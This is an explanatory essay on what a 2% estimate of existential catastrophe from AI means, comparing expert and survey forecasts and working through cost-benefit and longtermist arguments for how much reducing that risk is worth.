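# What to do with a two percent estimate of existential catastrophe

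## What does a two percent risk of existential catastrophe mean?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war, pandemics and runaway climate change could conceivably cause one, but most people who have recently estimated the risk were thinking of artificial intelligence (AI). Estimates range from far below 1% to near certainty. Two percent comes up often, and one person has used it in two different senses.

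In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, published a blog post called *Should GPT exist?* Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had just professed its love to a reporter, and some of the people writing to Aaronson wanted such models shut down. He opposed a shutdown, largely because he was curious about what later models might discover. To quantify that curiosity, he proposed a "Faust parameter", which he defined as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

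Some readers took this for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson put the chance of an AI catastrophe at "merely" 2%. Aaronson had never given such a forecast, but in March he gave one in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and it was also around 2%. This forecast was his probability that the generative AI race, which he dates from the founding of OpenAI, would play "a central causal role" in the extinction of humanity.

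The February number is a limit on the risk Aaronson would accept. It describes what he wants, so no discovery about AI could show it to be false, though he might change it in response to an argument. The March number is an estimate of the risk, which can be too high or too low whatever anybody wants. Deciding whether to accept the risk requires both numbers. One of the first people to comment on the February post compared an estimate with the limit, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI doom below about 0.3, so Aaronson, with a limit of 0.02, was being inconsistent. Both the 0.3 and whether anyone should accept a risk as high as 0.02 are open to dispute, but the commenter was right to compare the two, because someone whose estimate exceeds their limit should refuse the bargain.

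Surveys of policy preferences don't separate how large respondents think the risk is from how much risk they would tolerate. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who estimates the risk at 1% and would tolerate 0.1% gives the same answer as one who estimates it at 30% and would tolerate 5%.

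### Credence and expected value

An estimate like Aaronson's is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It can't be a measured frequency, because the twenty-first century happens only once. Someone with a 2% credence in existential catastrophe is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one marked ball from a bag of fifty.

On the standard account, a credence informs a decision through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cyclist with a $600 bicycle thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will steal it this year. The expected loss is 0.02 × $600 + 0.98 × $0, or $12. The cyclist will actually lose either $600 or nothing, but the $12 figure helps in deciding how much to spend on protection. By this measure, insurance is worth buying at $10 a year but not at $30, although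 a cyclist who could not afford another bicycle might sensibly pay the $30. A lock that cuts the chance of theft to 1% is worth $6 a year. The same method applies to existential catastrophe, but the loss is far harder to value than a bicycle.

### Event, cause, horizon and condition

When pressed for a forecast, Aaronson noticed that his probability depended heavily on the question's wording. Even before accounting for AI, he had put the probability of some existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, given the risks of nuclear war and climate and ecological collapse. He also expected AI to play some part in whatever happened, since it would soon play some part in everything. By December 2023, in *On being wrong about AI*, he was applying the 2% (which he joked he had reached by averaging his friends' opinions) to a still narrower scenario, the classic story in which a superintelligent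 machine pursues a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and destroys humanity along the way. His probability was "much higher" for a catastrophe in which AI was causally involved in some way. A nuclear war that grew out of rivalry between AI companies' home countries might count toward the March figure but would not count toward the December one.

Forecasters often ask about an event other than existential catastrophe. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered a catastrophe, linked to AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population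 within five years. That means over 800 million deaths, but humanity could survive it and recover. The definition also excludes some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control with few deaths. The choice of event can change the answer greatly even when the respondents stay the same. In a 2022 tournament, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert gave 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction.

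It is hard to separate AI from the other causes of a catastrophe. Aaronson compares this to the 2016 American election, where one can argue that Facebook's recommendation algorithm put Donald Trump in office without thinking it was the most important factor. The LEAP panelists disagreed about how separable the causes are. Some thought AI would be so involved in any disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the non-AI dangers were substantial risks in their own right. The median expert estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

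People sometimes change the time horizon of a risk estimate when they repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence and a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also shortens the horizon, to "this decade". Both may have taken the shorter horizon from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the exchange and who had spoken of the end of the decade. The change more than doubles the implied risk. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 is about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030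 is about 22% over the ten years.

The same arithmetic converts a risk per century into a risk per year. If the risk is the same every year and comes to 2% over a hundred years, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.98, so *r* is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Dividing 2% by a hundred gives almost the same result because the risk is small. Division is inaccurate for large risks. A 70% risk over three years is about 33% a year, but dividing by three gives 23%.

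The risk may not be the same every year, though. In the LEAP scenario where AI progresses slowly, the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Subtracting each figure from the next and dividing by the number of years gives an annual risk of roughly 1 in 5,600 until 2030, 1 in 2,200 from 2030 to 2050, and 1 in 5,000 from 2050 to 2100. This method is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers.

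The estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. The same experts gave 1%, 5% and 10% for those three dates if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. To get a single unconditional number, you have to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. Someone who thought rapid progress was 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely, ignoring the scenarios in between, would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100.

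Forecasts can depend on conditions that the forecaster doesn't state. One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* observed that an unknown share of optimistic forecasts must already account for the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, citing a low forecast as a reason against regulation is a mistake, because the forecast may be low only because the forecaster expects regulation.

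### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several of the most quoted recent figures are each one person's credence. Hubinger's is one, and another comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, without saying by when. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he agreed that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable figure, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither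 regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Group estimates also depend on who is asked and which answers are offered. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on March 11, 2026. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience was self-selected, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the book. The form also offered only seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", so an attendee with a credence of 2% and one with a credence of one in a million would have given the same answer.

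Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models a similar question. The median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect training data, including published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Combining the models' estimates with human estimates therefore counts the human estimates twice to some extent.

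Kauk took the question from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The survey dates from October 2023 and is out of date, but people still quote it. The 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so "the average researcher's estimate" can differ threefold depending on whether a writer uses the median or the mean. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, the median was 10%, and a quarter of respondents answered 1% or below.

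| Source | Event and condition | Horizon | Who answered, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years; slow AI progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same event; rapid AI progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Same panel | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
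| Kestin and Soares | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment; companies largely unimpeded | None | 89 self-selected attendees, March 2026 | Median 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |
| Kauk | Same outcome, no condition | None | 241 AI models, November 2026 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, in Shendruk | AI kills all humans | Ten years | One person, September 2026 | Over 10% |
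| Hinton, in International Business Times | AI kills all humans | Ten years | One person, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* | Human extinction | None stated | One person, cited October 2026 | About 50% |
| Williams, in the same work | Human extinction; no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | One person, reported September 2026 | 70% |
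| *History:* Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Median 5% |

Opinion poll percentages don't belong in this table because they measure the share of people who hold a view, not the probability of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled between May 29 and June 3, 2026, called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

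Differences in wording explain only part of the spread in the table. In an older exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The concerned group predicted 20% and the skeptical group 0.12%.

### The level of a risk and the change an action makes

All the figures so far are levels of risk. To choose what to do, a person needs to know how much an action would change that level, because the action's expected value is the stakes multiplied by the change in probability. The cyclist's lock was worth $6 because it reduced the chance of theft by one percentage point. If it hadn't stopped any of the local thieves, it would have been worth nothing, even if the chance of theft had been 50%.

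The level does limit how much a policy can achieve, since no policy can remove more than two percentage points from a 2% risk. Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude. The reader seems right that both risks should be reduced. But removing nearly all of a 17% risk has about eight and a half times the expected value of removing nearly all of a 2% risk, and it would justify a correspondingly larger sacrifice.

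One can state a change in two ways. A fall from 2.0% to 1.9% is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, and it is also a relative reduction of 5%. Only the percentage points can go straight into an expected-value sum. A 5% relative cut in a 20% risk removes a full percentage point, ten times as much. The LEAP forecasts show how far apart the two measures can drift. Going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 2030 more than twelvefold and the chance by 2100 only fivefold, yet it adds 0.92 percentage points by the earlier date and 8 by the later one. (Even these differences are only a rough guide to what speeding AI up would do, since a world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other respects too.)

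Aaronson discussed the same point at the opposite end of the scale with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said that for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regards extinction by AI as close to certain, raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% is as worthwhile as if both numbers were much larger. Expected value supports this if the difference stays fixed, because a gain of 0.001 percentage points is worth as much there as when the risk falls from 2.000% to 1.999%. It does not support valuing every doubling of the chance of survival equally, because going from 40% to 80% adds 40,000 times as much as going from 0.001% to 0.002%.

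Aaronson's own verdict on the AI race also depends on how much the race changes the total risk. He gave a 2% probability that the race would play a central part in human extinction and a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He concluded in favor of going ahead with extreme caution. If the race adds two percentage points of risk and removes two or more that humanity would otherwise have faced, the total does not rise, and the race does not breach a limit of 0.02. That holds when the alternative is no AI race at all. If the alternative were a slower race that kept most of the chance of saving humanity with much less of the danger, nearly all of the 2% would count as avoidable.

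## How much is it worth to reduce the risk, counting only people alive today?

The easiest way to value a cut in existential risk is to count the deaths it would prevent among people alive today. There are about 8.2 billion of them, so a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 164 million expected deaths. Cutting the risk from 2.0% to 1.9% saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. If the cut costs $100 billion, that is about $12,200 per life. The spending has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody.

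This calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everybody, although a permanent loss of control might kill few people. It is less accurate for a distant danger than for a near one, because if the 2% covers a whole century, many people alive today will have died of something else before most of the danger arrives.

Whether $12,200 per life is a good price depends on who is paying. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) notes that the charities GiveWell recommends save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who could keep saving lives at that price would want the $100 billion to reduce the risk by at least 0.24 percentage points. But rich governments routinely pay far more than $12,200 per life to protect their own citizens.

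### The value of a statistical life

Governments price small reductions in the risk of death with the value of a statistical life, an amount per death averted. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure adds up what many people are paid to take small risks, and isn't the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 workers each get $1,420 in extra pay for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, on average one of them dies, and together they receive $14.2 million. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025) says that American agencies rely mainly on wage data of this kind, often for risks around 1 in 10,000.

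At $14.2 million per life, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $14,200 to each American, or $4.8 trillion across 340 million Americans. If the United States paid the whole $100 billion itself, the benefit to Americans alone would be 48 times the cost, and other countries would be protected without paying anything. Removing the entire 2% risk would be worth $284,000 per American, or $97 trillion in total, about three times what the American economy produces in a year.

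The second calculation strains the method. Few people could find $284,000, and a 2% risk is 200 times the size of the risks from which agencies derive the figure. To see what goes wrong, take a person with wealth *w* whose utility is *u*(*w*) if alive and zero if dead. The most this person would pay to remove a risk *p* of dying is the sum *x* that satisfies

*u*(*w* − *x*) = (1 − *p*) *u*(*w*).

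When *p* is tiny, *x* is close to *p* × *u*(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), where *u*/*u*′ is the value of a statistical life, so the payment rises in proportion to the risk. As *p* grows, the person needs each further dollar more, so *x* rises less than proportionally. It can never exceed *w*, even if death is otherwise certain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that it would be worth giving up 70% of yearly consumption or more to cut a 10% risk of immediate extinction to zero. That figure could not double for a 20% risk, because nobody can give up more than 100% of their consumption.

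So $284,000 is an upper limit on what the average American would pay. It is less absurd than it looks, because it reflects the value of a person's whole remaining life and need not come out of one year's income. Spread over twenty years, it is $14,200 a year, about a sixth of GDP per person. The estimate of $14,200 total for a 0.1-point cut is more reliable, since that cut is only ten times the usual increment.

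### A catastrophe budget for the United States

Shulman and Thornley use this method to ask how much the US government should spend on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of nine billion. Most of their risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Treating these risks as independent, they get 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17% a century, which is 1.85% a decade at a constant rate. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

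The 17% is rough because an AI takeover or a nuclear war might kill fewer than 5 billion people. The imprecision matters little here because what follows depends on how much the risk falls.

Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. It would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays everything up front and gets the whole benefit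 ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

They chose harsh assumptions on purpose. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 points. Using that guess, the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. I would put less weight on that ratio than on the one based on the harsh assumptions.

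Half a percentage point is more than a quarter of the assumed risk for the decade. AI accounts for over half of that risk, but at most $10 billion of the money goes to it.

The case is weaker if the risk is lower. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the method to forecasts from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a 1% relative reduction in that risk is worth about $3.4 billion to the US government. That is a small sum by government standards, but it is far more than the $10 million to $50 million that the whole world spent on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to an estimate by Ord that the post cites.

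Shulman and Thornley conclude that even a government with no interest in future generations should spend far more on reducing the risk than the United States does. They leave a limited role for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand sacrifices that voters would refuse. Those sacrifices would also achieve little, because the benefits to people alive today already justify the best protections, and further ones overlap with them. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, so the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes catastrophic. Either measure alone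 reduces the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

The main exception is refuges in which a few survivors could outlast a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save hardly anyone alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists persuade the public to want refuges, and that the analysis then include what citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction. At $5 per American, that would fund $1.65 billion of refuges a year.

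### Covid-19 and Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums for AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He gets a similar result from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year, provided the spending works.

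His model adds the proviso. A selfish person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. Without any spending the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a share φ of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of that removable part. If *X* is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ(*X*) = δ₀ [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^*X*].

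In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and the two shares are each one half. Spending the first year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5%.

In Jones's baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with initial risks from zero to 2% and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he settles on at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

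The baseline answer is hard to reconcile with the $10 million Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the equation compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year. If so, the paper's spending shares are much too high. If the equation counted all ten years of lost consumption, even the first dollar of spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in the baseline to be worth its cost.

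Jones's simpler argument still holds, because it only sets an upper limit. If $100,000 is the most an American would pay to remove a 1% risk, and spending can remove half of that risk, then the whole effort is worth at most $50,000 per person. Over ten years, that is about 6% of GDP annually. How much of the 6% a government should spend depends on what the money achieves, and the two papers differ widely on that. In Jones's baseline, $31 trillion (a year's GDP) removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to remove at least a tenth of a point, which is about thirty times as much per dollar.

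Judith Chevalier, another economist, questions whether the value of a statistical life applies to extinction. Using it this way assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and people may disagree. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looks at what the United States has paid to avoid another extinction threat, asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of Americans dying in an impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

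Low spending on asteroid defense doesn't show that Americans value their lives at only $0.75 million when the threat is an asteroid. That conclusion requires Chevalier's assumption that more money would have bought more safety at the same price. Someone who buys a $5 lock for a $600 bicycle may have chosen it because it was cheap, not because they place little value on the bicycle. Chevalier also offers other explanations, including that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and that countries rely on one another to pay. A country that prevents an extinction also protects countries that paid nothing, whereas people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves.

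*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, suggests that the danger discourages spending to reduce it, because people who think humanity may not survive care less about the future. At a risk of 2% a century the effect is negligible, adding about 0.02 percentage points to a yearly discount rate that American agencies already set between 2% and 7%. A risk of 10% a decade would add about one point.

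### How much risk does the money remove?

Nobody has measured how much any of this spending would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction by imagining a vast number of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This restates the estimate in a form that is easier to picture, without giving a new reason to believe it.

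Ord raised concerns about this in the comments under *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, an online version of the chapter. He wrote that officials who carry out cost-benefit analyses usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on educated guesses, and that the package only just passes under the harsh assumptions. A package that barely passes on average probably contains parts that fail, he argued, and a government should drop those. He added that the benefits to Britain alone would be about 25 times smaller, because it has fewer people and puts a lower value on each life.

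Thornley agreed that the guesswork was a major problem. He replied that more reasonable assumptions might make each part of the package worth its cost, that the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, and that countries too small to pay alone could share the cost. Sharing looks necessary for Britain, since even a benefit-cost ratio of just over 20 falls below one when divided by 25. He also pointed out that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high.

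That last reply is right that ignorance about the exact effect is no reason to count it as zero, since expected value requires only an average. But the average has to include the chance of doing harm. Suppose a $400 billion program has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 0.2 points, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of raising it by 0.2 points. The average cut is 0.06 points, just under what the package needs on the harsh assumptions. One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety would do more harm than good, and observed that people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

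Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost each year, even before counting any effect on worse pandemics. A government could therefore defend these measures, which make up about $300 billion of the $320 billion package, without forecasting anything unprecedented.

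There is no such record for AI, but the AI part of the package is also cheap. We can instead calculate how much risk each sum would have to remove to be worth spending.

| Spending | Whose lives count, and at what value | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Everyone alive, at $5,000 per life | 0.24 points, or 1 in 410 |
| $400 billion package | Americans alive today; $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | 0.077 points, or 1 in 1,300 |
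| $400 billion package | All Americans in ten years' time; same values | 0.062 points, or 1 in 1,600 |
| $400 billion package | All Americans in ten years' time; $11.8 million, 3% | 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000 |
| $10 billion for AI safety | All Americans in ten years' time; $7 million, 7% | 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000 |

At 2% a century, the risk over a decade is about 0.2%, so the $10 billion would have to remove less than a hundredth of that risk. A decade of research seems more likely to do that than $400 billion is to remove a quarter of all catastrophic risk. The low threshold doesn't justify the spending if the research makes AI more dangerous on balance, and we can't infer much from it about whether a second or a tenth $10 billion would do as much as the first.

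The cost to count may be that of slower AI development rather than research budgets. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, notes in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and he doesn't expect that to happen because AI is worth too much. In a slowdown, people would go without some income and medical advances, but the same test applies. To pass it on the harsh assumptions, a slowdown that cost the United States 1% of one year's GDP would have to cut the risk over the decade by about 0.05 percentage points, a quarter of the decade's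 share of a 2% risk.

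## What changes when future generations are counted?

If only people alive today are counted, a 2% risk amounts to 164 million expected deaths. Many philosophers think this figure leaves out most of what humanity stands to lose. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

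Parfit's claim depends on counting more than deaths. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill only 82 million more. But the 82 million who survived the first war could rebuild and have descendants. Parfit pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilization began a few thousand years ago, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history.

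Parfit expected two kinds of people to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that later generations would have enjoyed. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress toward a just world, and the highest achievements in these probably lie in future centuries. Nobody has a good way to measure lost achievements, so people who try to calculate the loss from extinction usually count lives.

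Beckstead, Singer and Wage apply the argument to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago. Many scientists believe that the cold that followed nearly wiped out our ancestors. If it had, the deaths at the time would have been a trivial loss compared with the roughly 100 billion lives lived since. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because its readers are among the people who would never have lived.

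### The number of lives at stake

Estimates of how many people could live in the future vary enormously, mainly because of different assumptions about space travel and computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario he considered conservative, in which one billion people are alive on Earth at any time for another billion years, making 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) also allows for digital people and the settlement of other galaxies. Its expected number of future lives is around 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about such scenarios.

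Suppose, more modestly, that 10 billion people live in each century and humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries, or a million years. That is 100 trillion lives, about 12,000 times the number of people alive now. A 2% risk of losing them all amounts to 2 trillion expected lives lost. Cutting the risk from 2.0% to 1.9% saves 100 billion lives in expectation. If the cut costs $100 billion, that is $1 per life, compared with $12,200 when only people alive now are counted.

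Bostrom calculated from his figure of 10¹⁶ future lives that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In *Existential Risk* he writes that even a small probability of catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. He cites, among others, Jason Matheny, who estimated in 2007 how cost-effective it would be to prevent asteroid impacts large enough to cause extinction. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later put the cost of early asteroid detection at fourteen cents per life saved. Chevalier's figure for asteroid spending, which counts only living Americans, was about $0.75 million.

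### If the risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that calculations like these exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. He objects mainly that they assume humanity, once past the present danger, will live out its full million or billion years. Someone who expects the risk to stay at 2% per century can't assume that, because the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁸⁸.

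Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, observes that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point refers to the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million. People today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

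Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops the objection with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

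*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At 2%, this is 0.98/0.02 = 49 centuries. With 10 billion lives per century, the expected future holds 490 billion lives, not 100 trillion.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. A humanity that gets through has this century's value plus the expected value of the rest, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. Multiplying the two gives a gain of

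*f r* × *v*/*r* = *f v*.

If every century carries the same risk, removing this century's risk entirely adds one century to the expected future, whether the risk is 2% or 20%. A higher risk makes the removal more likely to prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future it would save, and the two effects cancel out. At 2%, the expected future grows from 49 centuries to 50.

When future generations are counted and the same risk returns every century, removing a 17% risk for one century is worth the same as removing a 2% risk, rather than eight and a half times as much. This is because humanity can expect fewer than five more centuries after surviving one at 17%, compared with 49 at 2%. Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points is worth more when the risk is lower. A cut of 0.1 points is worth a twentieth of a century at 2% and a two-hundredth at 20%.

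One century, at 10 billion lives, is still about sixty times the 164 million expected deaths among people alive today. Thorstad's model therefore leaves future generations with considerable weight, but it removes the astronomical numbers that would put existential risk above every other cause regardless of cost.

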